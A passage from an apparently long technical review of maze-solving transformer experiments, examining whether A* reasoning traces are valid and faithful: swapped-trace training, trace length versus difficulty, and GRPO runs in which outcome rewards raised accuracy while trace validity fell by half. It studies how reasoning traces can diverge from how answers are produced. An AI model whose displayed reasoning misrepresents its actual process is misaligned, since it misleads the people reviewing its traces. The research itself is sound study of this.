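The checker's classification makes the link between valid traces and correct plans look somewhat stronger than it is. Its "no error" group leaves out responses in which the trace broke no rule of A* but the plan did not match the trace. Counting these traces as valid, and assuming all their plans were wrong, lowers phi to 0.72 for the Searchformer-style-trained model and to about 0.8 for the Wilson-trained one. Valmeekam and colleagues see these mismatches as a sign that the trace is not faithful to whatever produced the plan. That may be so, but a model that relied on its trace and made a slip while copying out the path would produce the same mismatch.

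Pooling the five test sets may also hide a weaker association between correct plans and valid traces in some of them. The model trained on Searchformer-style mazes solved 562 of the 1,000 test mazes in that style and wrote valid traces for about 456 of those 562. Phi for this set is between 0.69 and 0.81, depending on how many of the 53 valid traces with wrong plans across all five sets came from it.

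The link between correct plans and valid traces is weaker still in long mazes, where barely half of the correct answers had valid traces, and it can almost disappear far from the training data. In an earlier version of the study, a model trained on 50,000 Wilson mazes solved only 25 of the 1,000 Drunkard's Walk mazes, and only one of those 25 plans followed a valid trace. The sample is small, but it seems unlikely that the model took the other 24 plans from a correct search.

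A valid trace strongly predicts a correct plan, but a correct plan is less reliable evidence of a valid trace, especially on long or unfamiliar mazes. Summarizing the relationship as a "weak correlation" obscures this difference. People who read traces can often confirm that an answer is right, and usually want to know whether they can also trust the steps that came before it.

Even a phi of 0.95 would not show that the model uses its trace to find the plan. Malformed lines are the most common error for both models, and a model that stops producing well-formed lines may be failing in a way that also ruins the plan. An unfamiliar or very long maze could cause both an invalid trace and a wrong plan without either one causing the other. Valmeekam and colleagues trained models on swapped traces to separate these possibilities, and found that trace validity fell to zero while plan accuracy mostly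 did not.

### Longer traces and harder mazes

The length of a trace may not match the difficulty of the problem, and this mismatch is easier to measure than errors in the trace. A model that is running a search should write more when the search is longer, and users often read the length of a large language model's trace as a sign of how much effort the problem took. In September 2025, Palod and colleagues, from the same research group, tested whether length tracks difficulty on mazes, where the number of steps A* needs exactly measures difficulty.

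Palod and colleagues trained a model with the same 380-million-parameter design on 500,000 Wilson mazes and correct traces. It solved 80% of new Wilson mazes, and its traces there tended to be longer when A*'s own logs were longer. On Searchformer-style mazes, the two lengths seemed unrelated. Palod and colleagues showed this in scatter plots, and Valmeekam and colleagues later reported the rank correlation in their journal version. Rank correlation is 1 if two measures put the mazes in exactly the same order and 0 if the orders have nothing in common. It was 0.98 on Wilson mazes and 0.02 on Searchformer-style mazes.

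The model also did poorly on nearly empty grids. Palod and colleagues built 100 problems, each with an empty floor of 22 by 22 cells surrounded by four layers of wall, and the model found a correct plan for only five. On some of the easiest, it generated text until it reached its 32,000-token limit without solving the problem.

Even an empty grid can require a long A* log. Every cell in the rectangle between start and goal ties for the lowest f, and in the log that Palod and colleagues print, A* closes all of them. If it breaks ties the same way elsewhere, it would close 121 cells to plan a 20-move path between a start and goal ten columns and ten rows apart.

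Empty grids are also extremely unfamiliar to a model trained only on Wilson mazes. These mazes have no loops, and walking around even a two-by-two patch of open floor would be a loop, so the training data contains no such patches. An empty grid consists almost entirely of them. Su and colleagues' Dualformer had a similar problem with mazes that had far fewer walls than those it trained on.

Palod and colleagues conclude that trace length reflects how close a maze is to the training data, and that the match on familiar mazes comes from "approximate recall" instead of computation adapted to the problem. The first conclusion fits the evidence well, but the second is harder to defend. The Wilson test mazes were new, so the model could not have memorised their logs. To produce a log of the right length, it had to work out at each step which cells were open and when the search would reach the goal.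 The validity results show that a model of the same design could do this with no detected errors for nearly all the Wilson mazes it solved. The model could apply what it had learned to new mazes of the same type but not reliably to other types, which is a serious limitation, but a different one from relying on recall.

The correlation of 0.02 is based almost entirely on trace lengths from failed attempts, because Wilson-trained models almost never solve Searchformer-style mazes. In an earlier version of the maze study, they solved none of the 1,000 in the test set. Some of the failed attempts may have stopped only because they reached the token limit. These lengths are good evidence that a long trace can be a sign that a model is failing, but they don't show whether length tracks difficulty on unfamiliar mazes that a model can solve.

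Results from large reasoning models, which train on a far wider range of problems, fall between the two maze figures. MIT News reported in November 2025 that researchers at MIT's McGovern Institute had found that the kinds of problem that take people longest also require the most processing from these models. The match is weaker for individual problems. In *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026), five large reasoning models tended to write longer traces for the visual puzzles that took people longer, with rank correlations between 0.16 and 0.30. Both studies measure difficulty by how long people take, which need not match the number of steps a model would have to carry out, whereas A* gives that number directly for the mazes.

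## Swapping traces between mazes, 2025 to 2026

Valmeekam and colleagues tested whether a model needs a relevant trace to find its plan. They trained models on mazes paired with unrelated traces and counted how many mazes the models could still solve.

### How the swap works

Let x_i stand for training maze number i, t_i for its A* trace and p_i for its plan. The three kinds of model train on these examples:

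```
answer-only      (x_i, p_i)
correct-trace    (x_i, t_i, p_i)
swapped-trace    (x_i, t_π(i), p_i)
```

Here π is a random shuffle of the maze numbers. On average, it leaves only one trace paired with its own maze, however large the dataset.

Every trace still appears exactly once. The swapped dataset therefore has the same mix of trace lengths, cells and costs as the original.

All three kinds of model use the same 380-million-parameter design, start from random weights, and train on the same mazes and plans. At test time, each model receives only a new maze.

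The correct-trace and swapped-trace datasets differ only in which trace goes with which maze, so any consistent difference between those two models must come from whether the traces match the mazes. The answer-only model is trained on the same mazes but far fewer tokens, and at test time it starts its plan immediately. If it does worse than the swapped-trace model, the extra tokens must have helped, but this comparison can't show whether they helped during training, at test time or both.

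### Results with 500,000 training mazes

After training on Wilson mazes, the answer-only model solved 10.0% of new Wilson mazes, the correct-trace model 79.9% and the swapped-trace model 83.3%. Accuracy was about eight times higher with either kind of trace, but the answer-only model's low score needs a separate explanation.

The swapped-trace model's 3.4-point lead is best treated as a tie. Chance in drawing the 1,000 test mazes could just about produce a gap that large, and retraining a model from new random weights can change its accuracy by more. After training on Wilson mazes, the swapped-trace model had no advantage on depth-first mazes.

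Training on Searchformer-style mazes produced a much clearer difference. The table shows plan accuracy for the original pair of models and for three repeat runs. Two of the repeats started from different random weights, and the third used a different shuffle of the traces.

| Test mazes | Correct-trace | Swapped-trace | Correct-trace, new weights | Swapped-trace, new weights | Swapped-trace, new shuffle |
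|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson | 40.8% | 45.8% | 43.3% | 48.5% | 42.8% |
| Kruskal | 44.6% | 51.0% | 44.3% | 54.9% | 49.6% |
| DFS | 19.9% | 29.0% | 20.6% | 30.7% | 28.8% |
| Drunkard's Walk | 62.1% | 95.4% | 66.3% | 87.8% | 92.5% |
| Searchformer-style | 56.2% | 89.1% | 64.9% | 86.8% | 86.4% |

The swapped-trace model won on every type of maze. Its lead was largest on the two types with loops, at about 33 points in the original runs and 22 points with new starting weights. On the three types without loops, the lead was between 2 and 11 points.

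Valmeekam and colleagues call these results "statistically robust" to the starting weights. Two sets of weights are weak evidence for that, and the five test sets aren't independent confirmations, since a model that happened to train well would do better on all of them. The large gaps are still convincing. On the Drunkard's Walk mazes, the worst swapped-trace model solved 87.8% and the best correct-trace model solved 66.3%, a difference far larger than the variation within either kind of model. The 2-point gap on Wilson mazes after the new shuffle could easily be chance.

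The published validity figures for the retrained correct-trace model seem to use a different denominator from the others, but they don't affect this comparison of plan accuracy.

### Does the swapped-trace model generalise better?

Valmeekam and colleagues write in the journal version's abstract that their corrupted models "generalize better on out-of-distribution tasks". This is true after Searchformer-style training in the sense that the swapped-trace model solved more mazes of every unfamiliar type.

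Generalising well can also mean losing little accuracy when the problems change, and by that measure the swapped-trace model did worse on the three maze types without loops. It was much better than the correct-trace model on familiar mazes but kept only part of its lead elsewhere. From Searchformer-style to Wilson mazes, its accuracy fell 43 points (89.1% to 45.8%), while the correct-trace model's fell 15 points (56.2% to 40.8%). Kruskal and depth-first mazes show the same pattern, as do the models with new starting weights.

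Drunkard's Walk mazes are the exception, but they are a weak test of generalisation. They have loops, like the Searchformer-style mazes used in training, and both kinds of model solved a larger share of them than of the training-style mazes, so they were unfamiliar but no harder.

### How the two kinds of trace fail

As expected, none of the swapped-trace models' traces passed the checker, but their errors show that the models had learned the format well. The table gives the share of each model's 5,000 responses with each type of first error.

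| First error | Correct-trace, Wilson | Swapped-trace, Wilson | Correct-trace, Searchformer-style | Swapped-trace, Searchformer-style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malformed line | 35.76% | 10.10% | 31.12% | 4.46% |
| Closes a cell not on the open list | 10.24% | 59.38% | 18.00% | 61.40% |
| Explores a wall cell | 2.98% | 30.52% | 3.34% | 34.14% |
| Any other error | 8.42% | 0.00% | 7.82% | 0.00% |
| No error | 42.60% | 0.00% | 39.72% | 0.00% |

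A model trained on swapped traces usually begins by closing the start cell of a different maze. That cell is not on the open list, so the checker rejects the trace at its first line. If the cell is a wall in the current maze, the checker records a wall error instead. These are the errors expected from a well-formed trace of the wrong maze, and together they account for 90% of the Wilson-trained model's responses and almost 96% of the other model's.

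The correct-trace models wrote malformed lines far more often than the swapped-trace models. A correct-trace model has to keep track of a particular maze throughout the log, whereas a swapped-trace model only has to write a log that would fit some maze.

Malformed traces could, in principle, account for the whole difference in accuracy. With Searchformer-style training, the correct-trace model solved 2,236 mazes across the five test sets and the swapped-trace model solved 3,103, a gap of 867. The correct-trace model wrote about 1,556 malformed traces. Only 303 of its correct plans followed an invalid trace of any kind, so at least 1,253 malformed traces came before a wrong plan.

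Judging by the same totals, the two models also seem to use their traces differently. The correct-trace model's plan was right only 10% of the time when its trace was invalid, whereas the swapped-trace model, whose trace was always invalid, had a correct plan 62% of the time.

Part of that contrast could arise because the correct-trace model tends to write invalid traces for the hardest mazes, but this can't explain all of it. The correct-trace model wrote an error-free trace for 1,986 mazes. Assuming both models took the same test, the swapped-trace model must have solved at least 1,117 (37%) of the other 3,014, even if it solved all 1,986. The correct-trace model solved 10% of those 3,014.

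A network of this size can therefore learn to solve many of these mazes without a valid trace, but the correct-trace model mostly did not. One likely reason is that it had learned to derive the plan from its own trace, and so failed when the trace was invalid. The counts can't prove this, because a model that loses track of its position in the maze might get both the trace and the plan wrong, even if it doesn't derive one from the other. They do weaken the broadest conclusion from the swap, that a trace's content never matters for the model writing it. A model trained on correct traces may still depend on them, even though they weren't necessary for good plans in this experiment.

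### What changed after May 2025

In their May 2025 preprint, Valmeekam and colleagues used 50,000 Wilson mazes for the main experiment and 500,000 for a supplementary run. The table gives plan accuracy for all three kinds of model.

| Test mazes | Answer-only, 50,000 | Correct-trace, 50,000 | Swapped-trace, 50,000 | Answer-only, 500,000 | Correct-trace, 500,000 | Swapped-trace, 500,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
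| Wilson | 4.0% | 50.1% | 51.6% | 3.3% | 31.9% | 70.3% |
| Kruskal | 2.1% | 49.7% | 51.9% | 2.1% | 34.3% | 75.8% |
| DFS | 2.8% | 30.8% | 41.7% | 2.6% | 18.1% | 52.5% |
| Drunkard's Walk | 0.0% | 2.5% | 26.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 12.9% |
| Searchformer-style | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% |

With 50,000 training mazes, the two trace-writing models tied on Wilson and Kruskal mazes, and the swapped-trace model was clearly more accurate on depth-first and Drunkard's Walk mazes. With 500,000, the swapped-trace model was more than twice as accurate on Wilson mazes. The group called trace correctness "an albatross" for performance.

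The journal version's results for Wilson training give little support to that remark. A correct-trace model trained on 500,000 Wilson mazes scores 79.9%, up from 31.9% in the preprint. The swapped-trace model rose less, from 70.3% to 83.3%, so its lead shrank from 38 points to 3. On depth-first mazes, a 34-point lead disappeared.

The low figure in the preprint probably reflects poor training more than harm from correct traces. The correct-trace model did 18 points worse on familiar mazes than its 50,000-maze counterpart, despite training on ten times as much data for more than twice as many steps. For the journal version, the group trained on the larger dataset for 250,000 steps instead of 200,000, which may or may not be enough to explain the recovery. The preprint alone would suggest that correct traces were a serious handicap on Wilson mazes, but its model could have done far better.

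The Searchformer-style results moved in the opposite direction. With 50,000 training mazes, swapped traces were a clear disadvantage on three of the five types.

| Test mazes | Correct-trace, 50,000 | Swapped-trace, 50,000 | Correct-trace, 500,000 | Swapped-trace, 500,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson | 28.5% | 6.8% | 40.8% | 45.8% |
| Kruskal | 31.7% | 8.6% | 44.6% | 51.0% |
| DFS | 12.0% | 14.3% | 19.9% | 29.0% |
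| Drunkard's Walk | 44.3% | 60.9% | 62.1% | 95.4% |
| Searchformer-style | 47.0% | 23.4% | 56.2% | 89.1% |

On its own type of maze, the swapped-trace model went from half the correct-trace model's accuracy to 33 points above it. Correct traces may help a model learn more from a small dataset, while swapped traces leave it to work out the route from mazes and plans alone, which takes more examples. Lehnert and colleagues found that correct traces helped most when data was scarce, which would fit this explanation. But the training settings changed along with the amount of data, and the two Wilson experiments in the preprint show how misleading the result of a single training run can be.

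The preprint warns that the result can depend on how the traces are shuffled. When the group shuffled the traces of the 50,000 Wilson mazes in a different order and trained again, accuracy on Wilson mazes fell from 51.6% to 41.5%, below the correct-trace model's 50.1%. The swapped-trace model still beat the correct-trace model on depth-first and Drunkard's Walk mazes, with 35.9% and 31.3%. After Searchformer-style training on 500,000 mazes, a new shuffle changed accuracy by no more than 3 points on any maze type.

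An early version of the paper also tried the swap on Sokoban, training on 50,000 puzzles and testing on ones whose solutions were longer than the training average. The correct-trace model solved 1.1%, the swapped-trace model 2.3% and the answer-only model 18.1%, so both kinds of trace made performance much worse. The group took this as further evidence that correct traces were no better than swapped ones, but the two trace models solved too few puzzles to show much about which traces are better. Lehnert and colleagues had found that correct traces helped slightly in Sokoban, with different models and easier test puzzles.

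The abstract changed less than the numbers. In 2025, Valmeekam and colleagues wrote that swapped traces left performance "largely consistent" with that of correct-trace models and "in some cases" improved it. The journal version uses "largely comparable", which is fair for Wilson training but an understatement for Searchformer-style training. It also drops "in some cases" from the claim about unfamiliar mazes and states without qualification that the corrupted models generalise better, even though they no longer lead on depth-first mazes after Wilson training.

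### Mixing matched and swapped traces

Valmeekam and colleagues trained models on 50,000 Wilson mazes with a quarter, a half or three-quarters of the traces swapped. Accuracy was high when all the traces matched their mazes and when none did, but it dipped in between. If the content of traces made no difference, accuracy should have stayed the same throughout, and if only content mattered, it should have fallen steadily as the share of swapped traces rose, so the results fit neither prediction.

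Kambhampati and colleagues reproduce the curve in their position paper and suggest that a model needs "perhaps a consistent pattern in the training data" more than it needs meaningful traces. If so, a dataset in which every trace is irrelevant is easier to learn from than one in which only some are, because the model can learn to treat every trace the same way.

The second column below gives the mixed models' plan accuracy on new Wilson mazes. The last two columns split that accuracy by whether the trace was valid, using values calculated from the published validity figures.

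| Traces swapped in training | Plan accuracy | Correct plan, valid trace | Correct plan, invalid trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter | 64.7% | 54.9% | 9.8% |
| A half | 61.8% | 50.2% | 11.6% |
| Three-quarters | 60.0% | 18.2% | 41.8% |

Total accuracy hardly changes from row to row, but the share of correct plans that follow a valid trace drops sharply. With up to half the training traces swapped, most correct plans still followed a valid search of the right maze. With three-quarters swapped, more than two-thirds of correct plans followed an invalid trace. The same shift occurs with Kruskal and depth-first mazes.

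This pattern suggests a second explanation for the dip. A model trained on a mixed dataset has to learn two skills. It can learn to log a search and copy the path out of it when the trace matches the maze, but it has to find the path some other way when the trace doesn't match. The first line is usually enough to distinguish the two cases, because a matching trace begins at the maze's own start cell. But the half-swapped dataset has only about 25,000 examples for each skill, while a dataset with one kind of trace has 50,000 for a single skill. Having fewer examples per skill could cause a dip even if consistency has no special importance.

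Adding training data would help separate the two explanations. A model trained on 50,000 mazes with matched traces and another 50,000 with swapped ones would have a full set of examples for each skill, but its data would be as inconsistent as before. If its accuracy recovered, the shortage of examples would be the better explanation. Training a correct-trace model on only 25,000 mazes would also show how much accuracy falls from halving the data alone.

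A dip of this size in single runs could also be partly chance, because a new shuffle of the same 50,000 mazes changed accuracy by ten points in the preprint. The preprint's scores of 50.1% for fully matched data and 51.6% for fully swapped data can't serve as the two ends of this curve, because the group trained those models for 85,000 steps and its later 50,000-maze models for 100,000. Both scores are also lower than those of all three mixed models.

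## Rewarding only the answer: reinforcement learning on maze models

The models described so far learned by copying fixed examples. Large reasoning models such as DeepSeek's R1 are also trained with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own traces and answers and training makes the successful outputs more likely. This training is usually outcome-based, meaning it rewards a correct final answer and ignores the content of the trace. Valmeekam and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to their maze models to see whether it would improve the traces. Every model solved more mazes of the type it had trained on, but the effect on trace validity depended on the starting model.

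### Sixteen attempts at one maze

The group used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the method behind R1. For each training maze, the model writes several outputs, choosing each token at random according to its probabilities so that the outputs differ. A program scores only the plan, for example with 1 if it is correct and 0 if it isn't. GRPO then turns each score r_i into an "advantage", which measures how much better or worse the output did than the rest of its group:

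```
A_i = (r_i − mean score of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's scores)
```

Suppose a model makes 16 attempts at a maze and four of them end in a correct plan. The mean score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each success has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.43 = +1.73 and each failure has −0.25 / 0.43 = −0.58. The table sorts these imaginary attempts by whether the trace was valid.

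| Trace | Plan | Attempts | Score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | Correct | 3 | 1 | +1.73 |
| Invalid | Correct | 1 | 1 | +1.73 |
| Valid | Wrong | 1 | 0 | −0.58 |
| Invalid | Wrong | 11 | 0 | −0.58 |

Training then adjusts the probability of every token in every attempt. Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025), in *RL in Name Only?*, another paper from Arizona State, reduce the quantity that GRPO maximises to

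```
J = (1/G) · Σ_i (1/L_i) · Σ_t ρ_(i,t) · A_i
```

Here G is the number of attempts, L_i is the length of attempt i in tokens, and ρ_(i,t) is the new probability of token t divided by its probability before the update. The full method also limits how far ρ can move at once. Every token in an attempt has the same advantage. If one of the successes were the 80-token output printed earlier for the 3 by 3 maze, the update would push up the probabilities of its 65 trace tokens and 15 plan tokens with equal weight.

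GRPO also makes a line such as "create 1 0 c1 c1", which adds a wall cell to the open list, more likely if the plan after it is correct. A faultless trace becomes less likely if the model makes a mistake in the plan. Samineni and colleagues argue that GRPO therefore amounts to a kind of supervised training, in which the model learns to copy its own successful outputs, including those with invalid traces, and to avoid its failures.

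### When the reward favours valid traces

GRPO has no term for validity, but it can still favour valid traces. In the table, three of the four valid traces led to a correct plan, compared with one of the twelve invalid ones. The average advantage is +1.15 for the valid traces and −0.38 for the invalid ones, so training on this maze would make valid traces more likely. If nine of the twelve invalid traces had led to correct plans, both averages would be zero, and training would favour neither group.

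Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, prove a general version of this. Let p be the share of attempts with a valid trace, α the chance of a correct answer after a valid trace, β the chance after an invalid one, and σ the standard deviation of the scores. For large groups, the average advantages are

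```
valid traces:     (1 − p) · (α − β) / σ
invalid traces:        −p · (α − β) / σ
```

Whenever α is greater than β, valid traces have a positive average and invalid ones a negative average. Wen and colleagues conclude that rewarding answers makes correct reasoning more likely, and they expect β to fall during training, which would strengthen the effect. But they acknowledge that the reward can reinforce a model's bad habit if the habit happens to produce right answers.

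*Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest case in which the reward does produce valid steps. The model sees two separate chains of points joined by arrows and must name the last point on the chain that contains a given starting point. Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no transformer of fixed depth can always do this in one step. A model could earn almost full reward inefficiently, by wandering back and forth along the right chain until it reached the end. The paper nevertheless proves that training a simplified one-layer transformer on final answers alone leads it to follow the chain one point at a time.

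The proof requires enough easy examples, which start near the end of the chain. Without them, learning becomes infeasible as the chains get longer. *VeriGate* (2026), a paper on scoring individual steps, describes a related limitation of GRPO. If all the attempts in a group get the same score, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that group.

The mazes differ from the chain task because a transformer can solve most mazes of a familiar type without a valid trace, as the swapped-trace models had shown. Puduppully and colleagues note that an outcome reward favours traces that help produce correct answers, whether or not they are valid derivations.

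### The runs

Valmeekam and colleagues started from the four models they had trained on 500,000 mazes with correct or swapped traces. They trained each model further on 10,000 new mazes of the type it was first trained on, with 16 attempts per maze, and tested it after 70 and 140 steps. Each step used a batch of 256, but they do not specify whether this means mazes or attempts. The 140 steps would cover the new dataset about three and a half times if it means mazes, but would use only 2,240 mazes if it means attempts.

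They report one run from each starting model, so the variation between GRPO runs is unknown.

### Wilson training: validity holds

The table shows results for the two Wilson-trained models before GRPO and after 140 steps. The swapped-trace model never wrote a valid trace.

| Test mazes | Correct-trace: plan accuracy | Correct-trace: validity among correct answers | Swapped-trace: plan accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
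| Wilson | 79.9% → 89.6% | 97.1% → 98.2% | 83.3% → 99.5% |
| Kruskal | 83.1% → 91.7% | 95.6% → 98.2% | 85.0% → 99.3% |
| DFS | 54.0% → 62.4% | 87.4% → 92.9% | 52.6% → 81.9% |
| Drunkard's Walk | 0.2% → 0.0% | – | 11.7% → 14.4% |
| Searchformer-style | 0.0% → 0.0% | – | 0.2% → 0.4% |

The correct-trace model's validity held steady or improved slightly. The size of any improvement is uncertain because the study's main results table lists higher starting figures for the same model, 97.7% on Wilson mazes and 92.0% on DFS mazes.

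The results support the main text's claim that GRPO does not consistently improve trace validity, but the study's abstract goes too far for this run in saying that accuracy rose without "any improvements in trace validity". The share of all Wilson test mazes with both a correct plan and a valid trace rose from about 78% to 88%, which accounts for essentially all of the gain in accuracy. Validity among correct answers on Wilson mazes had almost no room to rise because it was already close to 100%.

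Wen and colleagues' formula fits this run well. On Wilson mazes, the correct-trace model produced a correct plan after fewer than one in five of its invalid traces, both before and after GRPO. Valid traces almost always led to correct plans, so the reward kept reinforcing them.

The swapped-trace model nevertheless gained more. Its lead on Wilson mazes grew from 3 points to 10, and on DFS mazes, where it had been slightly behind, it finished almost 20 points ahead. The correct-trace model had nearly stopped improving by step 70, when it solved 88.9% of Wilson mazes. GRPO can only reinforce outputs that a model already produces, and the correct-trace model rarely solved a maze without producing a valid trace. It may therefore have had few chances to learn whatever method the swapped-trace model was using.

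### Searchformer-style training: validity falls by half

On Searchformer-style mazes, GRPO raised the correct-trace model's accuracy by 33 points, but the share of its correct answers that had valid traces fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. Accuracy also rose and trace validity fell on every other type of test maze.

| Test mazes | Correct-trace: plan accuracy | Correct-trace: validity among correct answers | Swapped-trace: plan accuracy |
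|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson | 40.8% → 63.7% | 89.0% → 52.1% | 45.8% → 69.0% |
| Kruskal | 44.6% → 68.8% | 93.0% → 49.9% | 51.0% → 75.5% |
| DFS | 19.9% → 27.9% | 85.4% → 50.5% | 29.0% → 41.6% |
| Drunkard's Walk | 62.1% → 91.2% | 85.2% → 45.7% | 95.4% → 99.2% |
| Searchformer-style | 56.2% → 89.1% | 81.1% → 43.4% | 89.1% → 98.5% |

A percentage of this kind can fall without the model writing fewer valid traces, because the number of correct answers is growing. During the first 70 steps, the share of Searchformer-style mazes with both a correct plan and a valid trace rose from about 46% to 54%, while accuracy rose faster, to 82.4%. In the next 70 steps, the share with both fell to about 39%, so the model was by then replacing valid traces with invalid ones, not just adding new solutions with invalid traces.

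The published figures also show that the plan came to depend less on a valid trace. Before GRPO, the model found a correct plan after about one in five of its invalid traces on Searchformer-style mazes. That share rose to more than three in five after 70 steps and more than four in five after 140. It is β in Wen and colleagues' formula, and they expected it to fall. The loops in these mazes probably made the rise easier.

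A high β explains why the reward no longer gave valid traces much advantage, but not why they became rarer. Valid traces were still followed by correct plans slightly more often than invalid ones, so by the theorem, validity should have risen slowly. But the theorem treats an update as a shift of probability between two kinds of trace. A real update changes weights that the model uses for every maze and every line, and the balance between α and β may differ between mazes.

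Across all five test sets, the share of responses whose first error was closing a cell that isn't on the open list rose from 18.0% to 40.2%, with most of the increase after step 70. Malformed lines fell from 31.1% to 21.7%, and mismatches between trace and plan fell from 6.7% to 3.8%. The checker looks for malformed lines first, so formatting errors may have hidden some illegal closings earlier in training, but this can explain at most 9 of the 22 percentage points.

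A model makes this kind of error if it leaves out the "create" line for a cell that it later closes. In the 3 by 3 maze, a trace that only closed (0,0), (0,1), (1,1), (2,1) and (2,0) would fail at its second line, even though those cells form the correct path. GRPO might encourage such omissions. The formula given by Samineni and colleagues divides by length, so each token in a short successful output is reinforced more than one in a long successful output. The same division reduces the penalty on long failures, which they see as a reason why outputs grow during training. Valmeekam and colleagues don't report trace lengths after GRPO, and an illegal closing could equally come from a search that has gone wrong. Measuring how often the correct path appears in the invalid traces would help distinguish these cases.

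The fall in validity alone doesn't show that the correct-trace model had stopped using its traces, because a trace with a few missing lines could still guide the plan. If the traces had become useless to it, the model would have come to work more like the swapped-trace model. The accuracy figures are compatible with this, since the correct-trace model solved 89.1% of Searchformer-style mazes after GRPO, the same as the swapped-trace model before GRPO.

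### Starting from partly swapped traces

Valmeekam and colleagues also applied GRPO to the three models they had trained on 50,000 Wilson mazes with some of the traces swapped. The table lists these with the two correct-trace models, in order of how often a correct plan initially followed an invalid trace. The figures are for the type of maze each model was trained on.

| Starting model | Plan accuracy | Share of correct plans after an invalid trace |
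|---|---|---|
| Correct-trace, Wilson | 79.9% → 89.6% | 2.9% → 1.8% |
| A quarter swapped, Wilson | 64.7% → 82.5% | 15.1% → 8.1% |
| Half swapped, Wilson | 61.8% → 87.9% | 18.8% → 26.4% |
| Correct-trace, Searchformer-style | 56.2% → 89.1% | 18.9% → 56.6% |
| Three-quarters swapped, Wilson | 60.0% → 91.2% | 69.7% → 86.8% |

Among the partly swapped models, GRPO reversed the order of accuracy, so that the model with the most swapped traces finished highest.

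Invalid traces became rarer in models where they initially accounted for few of the successes, and more common in models where they accounted for more, as one would expect from a method that reinforces whatever already works for a particular model. The turning point lies somewhere between 15% and 19% in these runs, but that range means little because the models differ in maze type and amount of training data, and each result comes from a single run. The starting share can't be the only influence, because the half-swapped model and the Searchformer-style model started from almost the same share and ended 30 points apart.

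Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) found a similar dependence on the starting point when they trained a small pretrained language model on 40 kinds of puzzle (*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*). They scored each kind by how often a second model, given only the trace, reached the same answer as it did when given both the trace and the question. Kinds that scored high before reinforcement learning tended to score high afterwards (rank correlation 0.62), but the score fell on 17 of the 40.

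## The same tests on pretrained language models, 2025 to 2026

The maze models described so far started from random weights and learned only from mazes. Several groups have fine-tuned pretrained language models, which have already learned from large amounts of text, on damaged traces. Fine-tuning means training a model further on a small, specialised dataset. Training on material from other problems' traces gave no clear advantage over training without traces. Traces for the right problem that contained mistakes were often nearly as useful as correct ones.

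### A* in English

Valmeekam and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B-base, an open model with about 8 billion parameters, on 50,000 Wilson mazes. They described each maze as a start, a goal and a list of wall coordinates, and wrote each A* step as an English sentence. The log line "create 0 1 c1 c3" becomes:

```
Adding Node with coordinates (0,1) in the open list with cost g=1 and heuristic h=3.
```

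They used LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. The table gives plan accuracy on all five types of maze. The last column gives how often the correct-trace model's trace was valid when its plan was correct. The swapped-trace model never wrote a valid trace before a correct plan.

| Test mazes | Before fine-tuning | Answer-only | Swapped-trace | Correct-trace | Correct-trace validity |
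|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson | 1.3% | 99.7% | 98.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Kruskal | 1.5% | 98.5% | 98.2% | 99.9% | 100.0% |
| DFS | 1.3% | 78.2% | 76.6% | 99.3% | 100.0% |
| Drunkard's Walk | 14.5% | 61.5% | 38.1% | 53.4% | 33.7% |
| Searchformer-style | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 6.6% |

Valmeekam and colleagues call these results "largely consistent" with those of their models trained from scratch. They point out that swapped traces produced large gains over the base model even though the traces were never valid. But the answer-only model gained as much or more on every type of maze except the Searchformer-style ones, which neither model could solve. The gains over the base model therefore show that fine-tuning on correct plans works, but not that the swapped traces helped.

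Neither of the main results from models trained from scratch reappears in pretrained models. Swapped traces had raised accuracy on Wilson mazes from 10.0% to 83.3%, but here they add nothing to answer-only training. They had also matched or beaten correct traces on most types of maze, but here correct traces do better on all five. The Wilson and Kruskal results are weak evidence because every fine-tuned model scores close to 100%. Depth-first mazes leave more room for a difference. On these, correct traces cut the failure rate from 21.8% to 0.7%, while the swapped-trace model did about as well as the model with no trace.

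On Drunkard's Walk mazes, however, the answer-only model beat both of the others. The correct-trace model also wrote invalid traces before two-thirds of its correct plans on these mazes, which agrees with an earlier finding that a correct plan on an unfamiliar maze is weak evidence of a correct trace.

In a footnote, Valmeekam and colleagues warn that Qwen's original training may have included maze problems, so the model may have needed to learn only the answer format. The base model's 1.3% on Wilson mazes doesn't rule this out, because a model that can solve a maze may still fail to write the path in the required form. Size could also explain the result, since Qwen has about 20 times as many parameters as the maze models. Training an 8-billion-parameter model from random weights on the same data would help separate the effects of size and earlier training. The group calls the results preliminary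 and reports one run of each kind.

The paper's printed example of a correct trace is also inconsistent. The prompt is for a path from (21,18) to (10,0), but the trace and path run between (8,8) and (16,16), and the trace starts by closing the goal. This is probably a mistake in the appendix, because a checker like the one used for the other maze models would reject such a trace.

### Wrong facts with right answers

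In *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, another study from Arizona State, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) tested pretrained models on questions about a passage of text. They built traces from two steps, first classifying the question and then picking out the facts needed to answer it. A program can mark each step right or wrong.

One passage lists jobs held by Morus Hasratyan, and the question asks who else employed Hasratyan during a job at Haigazian University in 1965 and 1966. A correct trace gives the relation between the two jobs as "during" and cites a job at the History Museum of Armenia from 1964 to 1975. An incorrect trace might give the relation as "overlap" and cite a job at a Royal Air Force college in 1959. Both versions of the training data end with the correct answer, the museum. The wrong fact still comes from the right passage, so this corruption is milder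 than a swap.

The group used three datasets. CoTemp QA has questions about events that overlap in time, Microsoft's MARCO pairs real search queries with web passages, and Facebook's bAbI tests simple deductions. The table shows the share of correct answers.

| Dataset and model | Answer-only | Correct traces | Incorrect traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoTemp, Qwen3-1.7B | 60.3% | 52.9% | 63.9% |
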